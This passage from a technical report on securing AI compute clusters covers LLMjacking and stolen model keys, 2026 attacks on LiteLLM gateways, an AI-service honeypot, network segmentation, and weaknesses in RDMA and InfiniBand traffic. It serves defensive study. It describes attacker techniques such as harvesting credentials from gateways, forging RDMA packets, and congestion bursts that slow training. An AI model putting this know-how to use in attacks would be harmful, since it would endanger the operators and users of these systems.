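Fireworks connects its breaches to LLMjacking, in which criminals use or resell a victim's paid access to language models and the victim gets the bill. Greig cites Google investigators who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access.

Fireworks was one of many victims that month. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, counted at least nine AI developer platforms that disclosed incidents in October, and had added three more by 3 November. Fireworks, Zeabur and Lightning AI gave stolen credentials as the root cause. Railway, which hosts software for developers, blamed a weakness in its build system, and Warp pointed to a supplier. Zeabur is closing down because of its breach. Read and McCarthy found no single flaw that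 connected the attacks, but in every public report the attackers searched for stored settings containing keys, especially keys to AI models.

Read and McCarthy of Wiz, a cloud security company, tracked the use of two companies' keys after they were stolen. In both cases, someone tested the key within 30 minutes of the reported break-in. For days afterwards, each key received only 14 to 120 unauthorised calls a day, apparently to check that it still worked. Then the attacker used one key to make about 800,000 calls in 30 hours, or roughly seven per second, and about 90% succeeded. The key's permissions allowed calls to data centres in any region, which spread the load so widely that the provider's rate limits stopped only about 6% of the calls. The calls ended when the victim dealt with the key.

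A company that cancelled the key within the first four days, before the flood of calls began, would have avoided nearly all the charges. To do that, it would have had to know about a breach at its supplier or notice a few dozen odd calls on a key that normally carried heavy traffic.

### LiteLLM gateways, 2026

LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway. It gives an organisation's applications one address for models from many providers, so it often stores the organisation's keys to all of them. It also issues its own virtual keys, which teams use to reach the gateway. In an August report, Microsoft (2026) reconstructed an attack on one such gateway.

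The gateway was exposed to outside connections. LiteLLM has a feature that tests whether an external tool works, and in vulnerable versions a logged-in user could use it to run any program on the gateway's server. A second flaw, in a web library that LiteLLM uses, could let a stranger bypass the login. Microsoft has high confidence that the intruder came in through the exposed gateway and considers the attack consistent with both flaws, but does not call them the proven cause.

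The intruder's code ran with the gateway's permissions, so it could read the settings the gateway had loaded at start-up. These included provider keys, the gateway's master key, and the address and password of its database, which held the virtual keys and each model's configuration. The intruder could find valuable credentials without moving to another machine because the organisation had collected them on this one.

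The intruder first copied the keys to outside servers, then installed cryptocurrency mining software. They then copied the database records and left a way to log back in, so replacing the provider keys would have fixed only part of the problem.

Microsoft worked from telemetry, mainly records of which programs had started which others. The clearest sign of compromise was that the gateway started command shells and scripts, which a program that forwards requests rarely needs to do. Microsoft recommends that defenders look for this together with unusual access to secrets, modified application files and new outbound connections, since any one of these alone can have an innocent explanation.

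Microsoft's report describes the attack and advises other operators, but does not describe the victim's repairs. It recommends protecting a gateway as carefully as an organisation's most sensitive store of secrets. In practice, operators should keep management pages off the internet, require a login everywhere, and give each team a virtual key with a spending limit. They should also keep provider keys in a dedicated secret store rather than in the gateway's start-up settings. This reduces what an intruder finds immediately, but the gateway must still fetch a provider key to forward a request, so an intruder who controls the gateway may be able to fetch the same key.

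Microsoft investigated two related cases. The first involved RAGFlow, a program that helps language models answer questions from an organisation's documents. An intruder changed one installation so that it copied each provider key as a user entered it. Replacing the stolen keys without first cleaning the installation would have exposed the new ones too. The second case involved Kestra, a program that runs automated workflows. The attacker probably used a flaw that bypassed the login. Kestra is designed to run programs, so access to the workflow editor was enough to run code. The installation also had access to the control interface of Docker, the software that runs containers (isolated packages for programs) on the server. This access let the intruder read the settings of other containers, including any passwords in them.

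### Services that anyone can reach

The LiteLLM attack needed two software flaws. Many AI services require none, because they have no login to bypass.

Developers of AI software often assume that only trusted people can reach the network. PyTorch and vLLM are designed this way for traffic between servers, and other tools for whole control pages. Ray, a framework that spreads computing jobs over many servers, has a dashboard without authentication and, according to its documentation, relies on a firewall to keep strangers out. Attackers have exploited Ray's open interface on a large scale, in a campaign that the security company Oligo named ShadowRay. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, accepts only local connections by default, but its documented setup for several users opens it to every network the machine is on. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) argues that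 exposed services are therefore a predictable result of how the software is distributed, and not only of carelessness.

Hammouchi and Lenzini cite a study that found 320,102 language-model services reachable from the public internet, across 15 kinds of deployment software. The services often lacked authentication and encryption, and those without authentication were concentrated on well-known ports, the numbered addresses that scanning programs try first. The total includes any service that answers from the internet, from a company's server to a model on a hobbyist's home computer, and some operators may have opened their services on purpose, so it doesn't show how many clusters are vulnerable.

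Hammouchi and Lenzini built a honeypot called InferD to study what happens to a service after it becomes reachable. A honeypot is a decoy with no real users, so anyone who contacts it is at least exploring. InferD imitates nine kinds of self-hosted software, including Ollama, vLLM and LiteLLM, and five kinds of commercial AI interface that normally require a key.

A decoy has to look like a working model, but attackers could misuse a real one. InferD therefore picks each answer from a prepared set, typically 40 to 60 variants for a text completion, and changes small details so that the same reply does not come back twice. When a request contains code, InferD records the code without running it. The server's operating system also blocks every new outbound connection from the decoy, so that attackers cannot exploit a bug in InferD to attack others from it. Because the answers are prepared in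 advance, a visitor can discover the deception by asking a question with a checkable answer.

The researchers ran InferD on one server for eight weeks between May and July 2026. The first probes arrived within hours, although nobody had advertised the address. These are the main results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests | 24,192 |
| Distinct source addresses | 2,342, in 61 countries |
| Sources that sent only one request | 71% |
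| Share of requests that only listed the models or fetched the front page | 64% |
| Requests to the LiteLLM decoy that carried attack code | 601, from three sources |
| Uses of planted credentials | 0 |

Most of this traffic was exploration, and many of the sources belonged to known services that scan the whole internet. About 1,660 sources (71%) sent one request each, while the remaining 680 or so sent an average of 33 each.

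The 601 requests with attack code targeted LiteLLM's tool-testing feature, which Microsoft connects to its gateway case. On a real server, the code would have searched for about 80 named settings that commonly contain keys to AI models, cloud accounts and payment services, then tried to use the server's own cloud identity to open secret stores. A larger version arrived three days after the first, with added support for Microsoft's cloud and for Kubernetes, so somebody was still developing the tool. The code would have sent back what it found as part of the reply to the attacker's own request. Hammouchi and Lenzini conclude that operators need to examine what a gateway sends back, as well as any new connections it opens.

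The InferD honeypot recorded the attempt, but nothing ran, so it could not show what a successful attack leads to. Microsoft's investigation found that attackers had taken keys from a real gateway, but it had only one such case. Together, the two sources make it likely that attackers repeatedly targeted LiteLLM gateways during 2026, though they don't show how often the attacks succeeded.

InferD recorded no use of its planted credentials, which would have raised an alarm if anyone had used them. This offers limited reassurance because InferD exposed the keys only to its own visitors and did not spread them to places where thieves search. Hammouchi and Lenzini present the whole deployment as a test of their instrument and make no estimate for the internet as a whole.

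### What recurs across the cases

All the main incidents involved stolen credentials, but at different stages. The intruders at Hugging Face and in the LiteLLM case exploited software first and collected keys afterwards, while the first Fireworks breach and the Uber theft began with valid credentials. Requests made with a valid credential resemble the owner's, which may be why Uber's alerts did not go off.

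The first machine attackers compromised mattered more for the systems it could reach than for the data it stored. Hugging Face's dataset worker gave attackers a route to several clusters, and Fireworks's development machines gave them a route to customers' data. Neither company has published a detailed map of the connections that failed. Dividing a cluster so that one compromised machine doesn't give attackers useful access to others is a separate design problem.

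The damage spread because the companies trusted one another. An attack on a cloud provider led to a breach at Fireworks, and keys and data held at Fireworks led to breaches at its customers. Cursor's own users were also affected. Old data made the damage worse, since much of what Cursor and Notion lost was records that neither company needed to answer live requests.

These cases are a small and uneven sample because they include only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, whether by choice or obligation. LLMjacking and cryptocurrency mining are relatively easy to notice because they produce large bills or busy processors, but a spy who copies a model once and leaves produces neither. The sample therefore probably overstates the share of attacks by criminals who want money quickly, and it provides little evidence about patient thefts by states or rivals.

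Victims also write most of the accounts, often before they know the full extent of the damage. Fireworks's list of stolen data grew between October and November, and Notion received two different descriptions of its loss within four days. Wiz and Microsoft see more than a single victim does, but both sell security products and see mainly their own customers' systems.

A honeypot can record attacks that victims never disclose, but it attracts only attackers who search the internet for open services. InferD could not have observed either Fireworks breach, because one began with internal credentials and the other at a supplier. None of these sources can show how often intruders read or alter traffic between GPUs. Ordinary monitoring misses RDMA transfers, so a victim might not know there was anything to report.

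## How can a cluster be divided so that one break-in does not spread?

Segmentation means dividing a cluster into zones and restricting the connections between them, so that an intruder who takes over one machine cannot simply move on to the rest. It has to cover both the network, which determines what machines an intruder can connect to, and credentials, which determine what the intruder can do there. At Hugging Face, a server that processed strangers' datasets gave an intruder a route into several internal clusters and the credentials to use them.

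### From a list of flows to a set of rules

Dividing a cluster begins with a list of the data flows it needs. For each flow, an engineer records the source, the destination, the content and which side opens the connection. Which side opens it matters because most firewalls automatically let replies through, so a training server can fetch files from a store that has no permission to connect to the server. Recording the cluster's traffic for a few weeks helps find forgotten flows, but someone still has to ask why each connection exists, or the new rules will keep allowing connections that were allowed by mistake.

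The engineer then groups components into zones. Components belong together if they need the same connections and would let an intruder do similar damage. A program that opens files from strangers should not share a zone with finished weights. More zones contain a break-in better, but each one adds rules to maintain.

The next measure is default deny, under which the network refuses every connection that no rule expressly allows. Cisco (2026) gives an example in a case study of a small AI platform it built in an Atlanta lab. One policy blocks all traffic to and from a chatbot. A second policy lets the chatbot look up the addresses of other services and send one kind of request to the shared model gateway. The chatbot cannot call a model server directly or open the gateway's administrative pages.

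Each job also needs its own identity. Rules based on network addresses are fragile, because the scheduler may restart a job on another server with another address. Cisco's design uses Cilium, networking software for Kubernetes. It gives each pod (one or more containers that Kubernetes runs as a unit) an identity based on labels such as its application and role, so the rules still apply when the pod moves. The labels are therefore sensitive, because anyone who can start a pod with the chatbot's labels in the same part of the cluster gets the chatbot's permissions. The job uses its own short-lived credential to open files.

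Finally, the engineer makes the management interfaces unreachable from jobs. The scheduler acts on behalf of every user, so an intruder who controls it can start jobs as anyone. Users can still submit work through one narrow interface in the zone where they log in. Jobs rarely need to contact the control plane, but Kubernetes puts a credential for its control interface into every pod unless the operator turns this off.

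### NIST's reference design

NIST's guides to high-performance computing apply the same approach to four zones: access, management, computing and storage. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) recommends several physical networks instead of one. Each has its own private address range and connects only the machines that need it. If one network fails, administrators can use another to find the fault.

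*High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata et al., 2025), a draft set of controls for such systems, specifies who may enter each zone. All users and administrators may use the access zone. In the computing zone, users may log in only to the servers that the scheduler has assigned to them. Only administrators may enter the storage and management zones, so users reach their files through a mounted file system. Privileges in one zone should not carry over automatically to another. Administrators should enter the management zone by an approved path, such as a single hardened gateway, that does not overlap with the paths users take.

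This division is coarse for an AI cluster, because ingestion, training and inference could all sit in the computing zone. The draft allows a user's processes to connect to one another across that zone. Users must pass multi-factor authentication to enter the system, but they may then move between servers under the same identity without repeating it. These allowances keep long jobs running, but they also help an intruder who has hijacked a session. According to the draft, a system with several tenants may need its own overlay.

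Administrator rights can also undo the division. In the 2024 guide, Guo and colleagues warn that full control of one computing server may give full control of every system in the cluster, depending on the configuration. They add that administrator rights cannot effectively separate storage from the computers that use it.

NIST published the final version of its *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* on 4 May 2026. It adapts 60 controls from NIST's general catalogue. The draft started from a baseline of 287 controls, including default deny, which it applied without any special allowance for supercomputers.

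NIST's overlays for AI systems are at a much earlier stage. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five planned topics: generative models, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and controls for AI developers. By 20 October 2026, NIST had published a concept paper and a discussion outline for predictive models, but no full draft. The developers' overlay, which matters most for training clusters, would connect the general controls to NIST's existing advice on secure development of generative AI. NIST replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the project's name in October, after an executive order told federal agencies to make that change in terminology.

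For now, an operator can use a finished NIST overlay for the computers but has to work out the zones for ingestion, training and inference without one.

### A worked example

Suppose a company collects text from outside sources, trains a model on it and serves the model to customers. It divides its cluster into five zones: ingestion, training, model storage, inference and management. The ingestion zone includes a store for finished datasets. The table lists every connection the company permits.

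| Opens the connection | Receives it | Permitted use | Limit on the credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Approved outside sources, through a proxy | Download data | Opens nothing in other zones |
| Training | Ingestion | Read finished datasets | One dataset, until the job ends |
| Training | Model storage | Save and reload checkpoints | That job's checkpoints only |
| Inference | Model storage | Load released models | Read-only |
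| Customers' gateway | Inference | Send prompts and receive answers | No administrative requests |
| Management | Each of the other four zones | Start jobs, deliver credentials, collect logs, release models | A different administrator credential for each zone |

Connections among five zones can run in 5 × 4 = 20 directions. The table allows seven of these, four of which start in the management zone, and the network blocks the other 13. It also blocks connections to the internet from every zone except ingestion.

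The last row is harder to apply to real software. In Kubernetes, an agent on each server calls the control plane, so the company would have to allow the agent's calls while blocking those from jobs on the same server. The company would also have to decide where to put the inference engines that generate practice answers for reinforcement learning. It could keep them inside the training zone so that frequent weight updates do not cross a boundary.

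### Following a compromised ingestion worker

Suppose a malicious dataset lets an intruder run code on an ingestion worker. The table compares the divided cluster with a flat one, where every machine can connect to every other and all workers share a storage key and a cluster credential.

| Zone | Flat network, shared credentials | Divided cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Reads and changes every dataset | Reads and changes the dataset in progress |
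| Training | Sends its own work to the training servers, which run it | Cannot connect |
| Model storage | Copies or replaces any checkpoint with the shared key | Cannot connect, and has no key |
| Inference | Sends administrative requests to the model servers | Cannot connect |
| Management | Starts new jobs with the cluster credential | Cannot connect |
| **Zones within reach** | **5** | **1** |

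In the flat cluster, the intruder needs only one software flaw, because the training software accepts work from any machine that can reach it and the shared credentials give access to everything else. The intruder can also send stolen data straight to the internet. The divided cluster allows outgoing traffic only to approved data sources, although an intruder who could upload files to one of them might still use it to carry data out.

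The count of one covers only connections, but data also crosses the boundary, because the training job later reads whatever the worker wrote. If the intruder only altered the text, the model is trained on the altered text. If the intruder planted a file that exploits a flaw in the training job's loader, the intruder's code runs in the training zone, which can connect to ingestion and model storage. That raises the count to three, though the job's credential gives access only to its own checkpoints.

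To reach inference, the intruder would have to tamper with a checkpoint, wait for the company to release it, and find a flaw in the program that loads it. Each step takes time and gives the company another chance to notice. File formats that cannot contain code make the last two steps harder.

The result also depends on where the network enforces its rules. Cilium runs in each server's operating system, so an intruder who breaks out of a container and gains full control of the server can bypass it. At Hugging Face, the intruder took over the server beneath the worker. The company should therefore give ingestion its own servers and repeat the main rules on the switches or on network cards that the server cannot reconfigure.

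### Separating tenants and untrusted code

In *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services*, Watson, Kawafi and colleagues (2026) describe how they divided part of Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer for AI research at the University of Bristol, among tenants. One purpose is to let researchers analyse sensitive data, such as medical records. Each tenant gets two networks. The access network contains the entry points and a store of approved container images. The isolated network contains the cluster that does the computing. It has no direct public connection, so requests must pass through a proxy in the access network. Network policies also prevent one tenant's pods from connecting to another's.

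These policies do not govern RDMA traffic, which bypasses the operating system. The Bristol team therefore gives each job its own identifier on the fast network, and the switches deliver RDMA traffic only between machines with the same identifier. The isolation barely affected speed. Small messages took about 3.11 microseconds under Kubernetes with or without it, compared with 2.22 microseconds without Kubernetes, and large transfers still reached the network's full 200 gigabits per second. The hardware is a tighter limit than speed, because each isolated pod occupies one of only three slots that a network card offers to users.

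The design has a serious gap because jobs that use the fast network run in a part of the cluster that permits privileged containers, since they need drivers and software libraries from the server itself. Watson and colleagues write that this "undermines the intent of the isolation model". The jobs with the strictest network separation therefore have unusually broad rights on their own servers. The team suggests that rules on what each job may do on its server could be safer.

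Training a model to use tools, as Chen and colleagues did with Thomson, can bring untrusted code into a cluster, because some tools run programs that the model writes. Nobody has reviewed these programs, and a malicious document that the model read may have influenced them. They should run on separate servers that have no route to the weights and no credentials useful to an attacker. The trainer can send programs to those servers and receive the results, but the results are still untrusted input.

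### How a division fails

**Shared credentials.** A firewall cannot identify who is using a valid key, so a stolen key works over any permitted connection. If ingestion and training use one key for the same storage system, an intruder on an ingestion worker can read checkpoints without connecting to a training server. Keys also spread through documents, such as the original test plan for Cisco's lab, which contained an API key in plain text. Cisco now says the lab must replace that key.

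Every zone tends to need services such as name lookup, logging, monitoring and software images. If all zones can reach the same service, an intruder can attack it from the least protected zone and use it to reach the others, especially if it installs software or has administrator rights on each server. Even if a shared file system has no security flaw, zones that cannot connect directly can exchange files through it. An operator can run a separate copy of a service in each zone, or have the service fetch what it needs from the zones, with jobs blocked from opening connections to it.

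The network can also be a shared service. Cisco's lab has two Kubernetes clusters, one for applications and one for security software, on separate networks. Both networks connect to the same routing domain, so traffic can pass between the clusters unless another rule stops it.

Temporary exceptions to isolation can become permanent. For example, an administrator may open a route to the internet for an afternoon so that a team can get one software package, and then never close it. Cisco's lab has a "temporary" bypass at the edge of its AI platform, where a firewall is installed in the rack but not configured. Each exception should have an owner and a date on which it expires automatically. The lab removes external addresses automatically in a similar way, since its network advertises an address only while the service behind it is running.

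The Bristol team found a similar problem with its network identifiers. Kubernetes kept each one reserved until somebody deleted the finished job's record, so the supply gradually ran out. The team added a time limit. The shortage drew attention to this problem, but a forgotten firewall exception causes no shortage and breaks no job, so nobody has a reason to look for it.

### Testing with connections that should fail

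To find forbidden connections that succeed, an operator has to run a harmless job in each zone, with that zone's normal credentials, and try to connect to places that should refuse the connection. Ordinary use won't reveal these failures, because people complain only when a permitted connection doesn't work.

The worked example needs at least 17 such tests, 13 between zones and four from the closed zones to the internet. The permitted connections also need tests, to confirm that an inference server cannot overwrite a model and that a training job cannot read another job's checkpoint. The operator should repeat the tests after every change to the network and check that each refusal appears in the logs.

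A failed connection is weak evidence of isolation on its own, since a connection to a machine that is switched off also fails. In the Bristol tests, Watson and colleagues ruled this out by first confirming that two containers with the same network identifier could communicate, both on the same server and across two servers. They then changed the identifier on one side, and communication stopped. Finally, they gave a third container the identifiers of one of the first two, as if it had stolen them. It still could not join, because the system also checks a property of the container that software inside it cannot change. The team describes the test as preliminary, and it did not cover an intruder who uses a privileged container to take over the server.

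Reading the configuration is a poor substitute for testing. Cisco's default-deny policy contains a single empty rule for each direction, which blocks all traffic in Cilium's format but allows all traffic in the standard Kubernetes format. An engineer who copied the rule from Cilium's format into the Kubernetes one would allow all traffic into and out of the zone, though the policy would still appear to block it.

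Cisco's case study is unusually frank about which tests are missing. The platform has ten servers and 16 GPUs, and its design has five boundaries, one inside another. In August 2026, they were in this state:

| Boundary | State |
|---|---|
| Edge of the company's network | Firewall installed but not configured |
| Edge of the AI platform | Not enforced; temporary bypass in place |
| Kubernetes cluster | Deployed |
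| Namespace (a named section of the cluster) | Default deny deployed; refusal tests pending |
| Individual pod | Deployed; full set of rules not yet confirmed |

Cisco had defined two tests of whether the network refuses unauthorized connections but had not recorded results for either. In one, a pod in a new namespace tries to reach a model server before any rule permits it. In the other, a pod tries to move laterally to another part of the cluster, and the network should refuse and log the attempt. Cisco did test its prompt filter, which blocked malicious prompts and an unsafe answer but missed a password and an API key.

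Cisco writes that a compromised pod would have to cross all five boundaries to send data to the internet, but two were not in force and the namespace boundary was untested. Cisco also says that applications cannot bypass its prompt filter, because default deny forces them through the gateway where the filter works, but the default-deny rule is the same one that was untested at the namespace boundary.

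Cisco replies that its defence in depth "holds by design" even before the tests, because the filter would still limit data theft and a separate tool would record the traffic. But if default deny fails, a pod can connect directly to an outside address, bypassing the filter at the gateway. The recording tool would log the theft but not stop it.

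## Can the traffic that keeps GPUs synchronised be read or altered?

In most clusters it can, because the traffic is usually unencrypted. An attacker who controls a switch or taps a cable can read it and may be able to change it. This is harder for an attacker with only an ordinary account on one server, but researchers have injected packets into other users' connections in the laboratory. The firewall rules and Kubernetes policies that divide the rest of a cluster do little to prevent this, because traffic between GPUs uses RDMA.

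### Why RDMA is fast and hard to inspect

On an ordinary connection, the server's operating system handles every packet. It copies the data between a program's memory and the network card, and a firewall can examine each packet on the way. With RDMA, a program needs the operating system only to set up the connection:

1. The program registers a region of its memory, which lets the network card read and write there directly.
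2. It creates a queue pair, RDMA's equivalent of one end of a connection, with one queue for sending and one for receiving.
3. It exchanges details with its partner, including the queue pair's number, a starting sequence number, a memory address and a memory key.
4. To send data, the program places a request in its queue. The card fetches the data from memory and transmits it. The receiving card checks the numbers in the packet's header and writes the data straight into the partner's memory.

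Neither operating system handles the packets in the last step, so a firewall in either one cannot examine them. Putting software back in the path loses most of the speed. *JANUS* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured 197 gigabits per second on a direct RDMA link under traffic like that of language-model training, and 24.6 with FreeFlow, an older system that passes RDMA traffic through software. At 200 gigabits per second, a packet with 4,096 bytes of data arrives every 164 nanoseconds, which leaves a general-purpose processor very little time for each one.

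Some systems compromise by having the operating system approve each queue pair when a program creates it. After that, nothing checks individual packets, so an attacker can get approval for a harmless connection and then send forged packets.

### InfiniBand's keys

InfiniBand is a network standard with RDMA built in, common in supercomputers and AI clusters. Its main rival is RoCE, which runs RDMA over Ethernet. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) says that RoCE adopted InfiniBand's transport protocol largely unchanged. Many of InfiniBand's weaknesses therefore also affect RoCE.

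A central program called the subnet manager configures an InfiniBand network. It assigns addresses, sets routes and decides which machines may communicate. The network cards and switches then enforce these decisions by checking keys:

| Key | What it controls | Who sets it | Where the check happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management key (M_Key) | Changes to a device's network settings | Subnet manager | The device itself |
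| Partition key (P_Key) | Which machines can exchange packets | Subnet manager, following the administrator's groups | Receiving card, and the switch if the operator enables it |
| Queue key (Q_Key) | Messages sent without a lasting connection | The communicating programs | Receiving card |
| Remote memory key (R_Key) | Access to one region of memory from another machine | The receiving side, when it registers the memory | Receiving card |

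A fifth key, the L_Key, controls a program's access to registered memory on its own machine.

Partition keys are the main way to separate tenants. Each key has 16 bits, of which 15 identify the group and one marks a machine as a full or limited member. Two machines can communicate only if they have the same group number and at least one is a full member. A provider could make a shared storage service a full member and its customers' servers limited members, so that every customer could reach the storage but not the other customers.

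The management key protects all the other settings, but how well the key itself is protected depends on configuration. NVIDIA, the main maker of InfiniBand equipment, documents several levels of protection. At the lowest, a device includes its management key in its reply to any request for port information. Devices can also drop the protection if they report a wrong key and the subnet manager does not respond within a set period. This lets a replacement manager take over after a crash, but it also helps an attacker who can stop the real one from responding. An operator can make the period infinite, but this makes recovery harder.

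NVIDIA describes these keys as "access tokens" that play no part in cryptographic operations, so they do not encrypt the traffic. A packet carries its partition key and any queue or memory key in readable form, next to the data, so an eavesdropper who captures one packet learns the numbers needed to imitate it. In 2020, Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues called this protection weak and proposed encrypting RDMA traffic on the network card. They pointed out that an attacker who alters a packet in transit to memory containing program code can make the receiving machine run the attacker's code.

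### Hardware enforcement and the ReDMArk attacks

NVIDIA argues in *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* that because hardware checks the keys, even an intruder with full administrator rights on a server cannot override the checks. This is an advantage over a firewall in the operating system, which the same intruder could turn off. NVIDIA also writes that encrypting every byte could reduce speed.

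The hardware checks whether a packet carries the right numbers, but not whether the right machine sent it. In *ReDMArk*, Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues (2021) exploited this gap by impersonating other machines to inject packets into existing connections. They also gained unauthorised access to memory and disrupted service. They concluded that InfiniBand's protections were insufficient against attackers inside the network or on ordinary servers. In a later talk, Taranov counted ten vulnerabilities and six working attacks.

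Two of the weaknesses are in the design rather than in any one product. Taranov explains that a user without administrator rights can create a queue pair manually and choose its destination and sequence numbers. The packet header also omits the sender's queue pair number, so the receiving card cannot use that number to tell a forged packet from a real one. An attacker still has to learn the victim's numbers, but ReDMArk showed that queue pair numbers and memory keys were predictable. A 32-bit memory key has about 4.3 billion possible values, but this gives little protection if a card assigns keys in a regular pattern.

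Developers can weaken the checks further. A memory key works only within a protection domain, which is a group of queue pairs and memory regions. If a developer puts all of a service's clients in one domain, the card will accept a packet from one client that carries a valid key for another client's memory.

NVIDIA's detailed guidelines say that device identifiers are stored in rewritable flash memory and that an untrusted card could report a false one. This contradicts the company's less detailed article, which says that each device's hard-coded identifier makes spoofing "nearly impossible". The guidelines recommend giving the subnet manager a fixed list of which device belongs on which switch port, so that it can ignore a card that doesn't match.

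#### What has changed since 2021

Operators can now turn on several defences. Besides the fixed list, NVIDIA's guidelines cover regularly replacing management keys and using a filter in the network card that stops a server from sending management packets. Another setting prevents a tenant with administrator rights from switching the filter off. These measures make it much harder to take over the network's configuration, but they do not hide data or prove who sent an ordinary packet.

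The underlying design of InfiniBand and RoCE has changed less. Xing and Hsu, who led development of the 2022 defence Bedrock, traced many of the vulnerabilities to the hardware of RDMA network cards, which software updates cannot easily correct. They also noted that RDMA systems leave no audit trail. In February 2026, Chen and colleagues still listed connection hijacking and unauthorised memory access among current threats, and used the ReDMArk researchers' public tools to generate hostile traffic. But they were testing a defence, so their results do not show how often the old attacks succeed on the latest cards.

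### Slowing a cluster without reading anything

An attacker can also disrupt training with traffic that breaks no access rule. *LoRDMA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates such an attack, which exploits two mechanisms that Ethernet networks use to carry RDMA traffic.

The first mechanism prevents packet loss, which RDMA cards handle badly. When a switch's queue grows too long, the switch sends a pause signal to the device feeding it. The second mechanism reduces congestion at its source. Switches mark packets that pass through a long queue, and the receiver signals the sender to slow down. Senders cut their rate sharply and raise it again in small steps.

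In the LoRDMA attack, several machines send short bursts to the same switch port at once. The queue fills, and the switch pauses its neighbours, whose own queues then fill as well. These neighbours mark packets from unrelated senders, which slow down even if they share no link with the bursts. Wang and colleagues measure the damage to one sender over a period *T* as

∫ (R₀ − R(t)) dt,

where R₀ is its original rate and R(t) its actual rate at each moment. The result is the amount of data that the sender would otherwise have sent. Because the rate recovers slowly, a burst of a few milliseconds or less does damage long after it ends, and the attacker's average traffic stays low enough to attract little attention.

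In simulations, attackers who controlled about 2% of the machines affected almost every data flow in the network, with average slowdowns between 8% and 53%. On a real cloud cluster, performance in a standard test of GPU communication fell by 18% to 56%. If a 56% loss means that transfers run at 44% of their former speed, they would take 2.3 times as long, and a training job that spent a fifth of its time waiting for the network would need about 25% longer for each step.

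Encryption does not help against this attack, because the bursts can be valid traffic. Giving tenants separate switches would prevent it, but then they could not share spare capacity. Newer networks may be less exposed. Ultra Ethernet, a recent standard for AI networks, can recover lost packets quickly, so it does not need the pause signals. It still slows senders when switches report congestion, so an attacker could presumably cause some delay.

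### Four ways to encrypt the traffic

For RDMA, encryption has to take place in the network card or another device on the path. The four main protocols differ in how far the data travels before something decrypts it:

| Protocol | What it encrypts | Where plaintext reappears | Who holds the keys | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | Traffic on one link | In every switch along the path | The devices at each end of the link | Every port on the path must support it |
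| IPsec | Traffic between two hosts or gateways | At the host or gateway that ends the tunnel | Those two hosts or gateways | Many keys in a large job; possible delay |
| PSP | Traffic between two hosts, with a key per connection | At the receiving host | The two hosts and their cards | Cards and software that support it |
| Ultra Ethernet transport security | Traffic within a job or other group | At the receiving member | Every member and the service that distributes keys | New cards, and 28 to 32 extra bytes per packet |

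MACsec protects against someone who taps a cable, but not against someone who controls a switch. In Hoefler and colleagues' example network, packets between nearby servers pass through three switches, and MACsec would decrypt them in all three. The other protocols can keep the data encrypted until it reaches its destination.

IPsec normally uses a separate key for each direction between two hosts. A job in which 1,024 servers all communicated with one another would have

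1,024 × 1,023 = 1,047,552

such keys, with 1,023 outgoing and 1,023 incoming keys on each server. Google designed PSP to reduce the burden on network cards. A receiving card can recompute each connection's key from a master key and a number in the packet, so it doesn't have to store a key for every sender.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* argues that data centres need MACsec, IPsec and Ultra Ethernet's encryption together. Rambus, the company behind the article, sells all three. Combining them makes most sense where they cover different traffic, such as IPsec for a link between two data centres and Ultra Ethernet within each. Adding MACsec to either would also protect the packet headers they leave readable, but only between switches.

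End-to-end encryption also conflicts with a common way to speed up training. NVIDIA's SHARP technology has the switches do some of the arithmetic in collective operations, which reduces the servers' work. The switches cannot add gradients they cannot read, so the operator has to either give up this speedup or trust the switches with the encryption key.

### One key for a whole group

Ultra Ethernet uses group keys so that each pair of servers doesn't need its own key. The operator defines a secure domain, which can cover one job or several, and a management service gives every member the same key. Members use this key with AES-GCM, a standard method that encrypts each packet and attaches a 16-byte tag. The receiver recalculates the tag and rejects the packet if anyone without the key has changed it. In total, this protection adds less than 0.8% to the size of a packet carrying 4,096 bytes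 of data.

Ultra Ethernet's encryption is optional. Without it, write access to a buffer depends mainly on another access token, the job number in the packet.

Members can encrypt with the group key directly or derive a separate key for each sender:

sender's key = KDF(group key, sender's address).

A key derivation function (KDF) always gives the same result for the same inputs and cannot be reversed, so an outsider who obtained one sender's key could not work out the group key from it. But every member has the group key and can look up the addresses, so any member can calculate every other member's key.

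An intruder who compromises one member can therefore decrypt the whole group's traffic and create packets with valid tags that appear to come from another member. To read other members' traffic, the intruder must also capture it, for instance from a compromised switch, because the network normally delivers packets only to their destination.

The damage an intruder can do with the group key depends on what the servers already share. In a training job with plain data parallelism, a compromised server already has all the weights, so the key exposes little more than the other servers' individual gradients. The risk is greater when inference servers in a group handle different customers' prompts, because an intruder on one server could decrypt KV caches sent between the others. It is greatest if the operator puts several tenants in the same domain. A separate domain for each job limits the damage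 but gives the management service more keys to distribute, and anyone who takes over that service gets all of them.

Sharing a key also complicates the use of AES-GCM, which needs a different starting value for every packet. Using a value twice with the same key can reveal information about both messages and help an attacker forge others. Since all members may use the same key, the protocol has to ensure that no two of them ever choose the same value, so each packet carries a counter that never repeats for its sender.

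Each key is also safe for only a limited number of packets, which Hoefler and colleagues put between 2²⁷ and 2³⁴·⁵, depending on the assumptions about the attacker. The servers in the 64-GPU example send one another 252 GB of gradients every five seconds. If they all used the group key directly, with 4,096 bytes of data in each packet, they would reach the lower limit in about 11 seconds and the upper one in about 33 minutes. Ultra Ethernet can derive new keys automatically as the packet counter rises, and receivers keep both the old and new keys during a change so that training can continue.

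Encryption alone does not stop a replay attack, in which someone records a valid packet and resends it later. A receiver can recognise an old packet by its sequence number, but only if each new connection starts from a number the attacker has not already recorded. The endpoints of an encrypted Ultra Ethernet connection therefore agree on a safe starting number, either through one extra round trip or by storing the number at which the previous connection ended.

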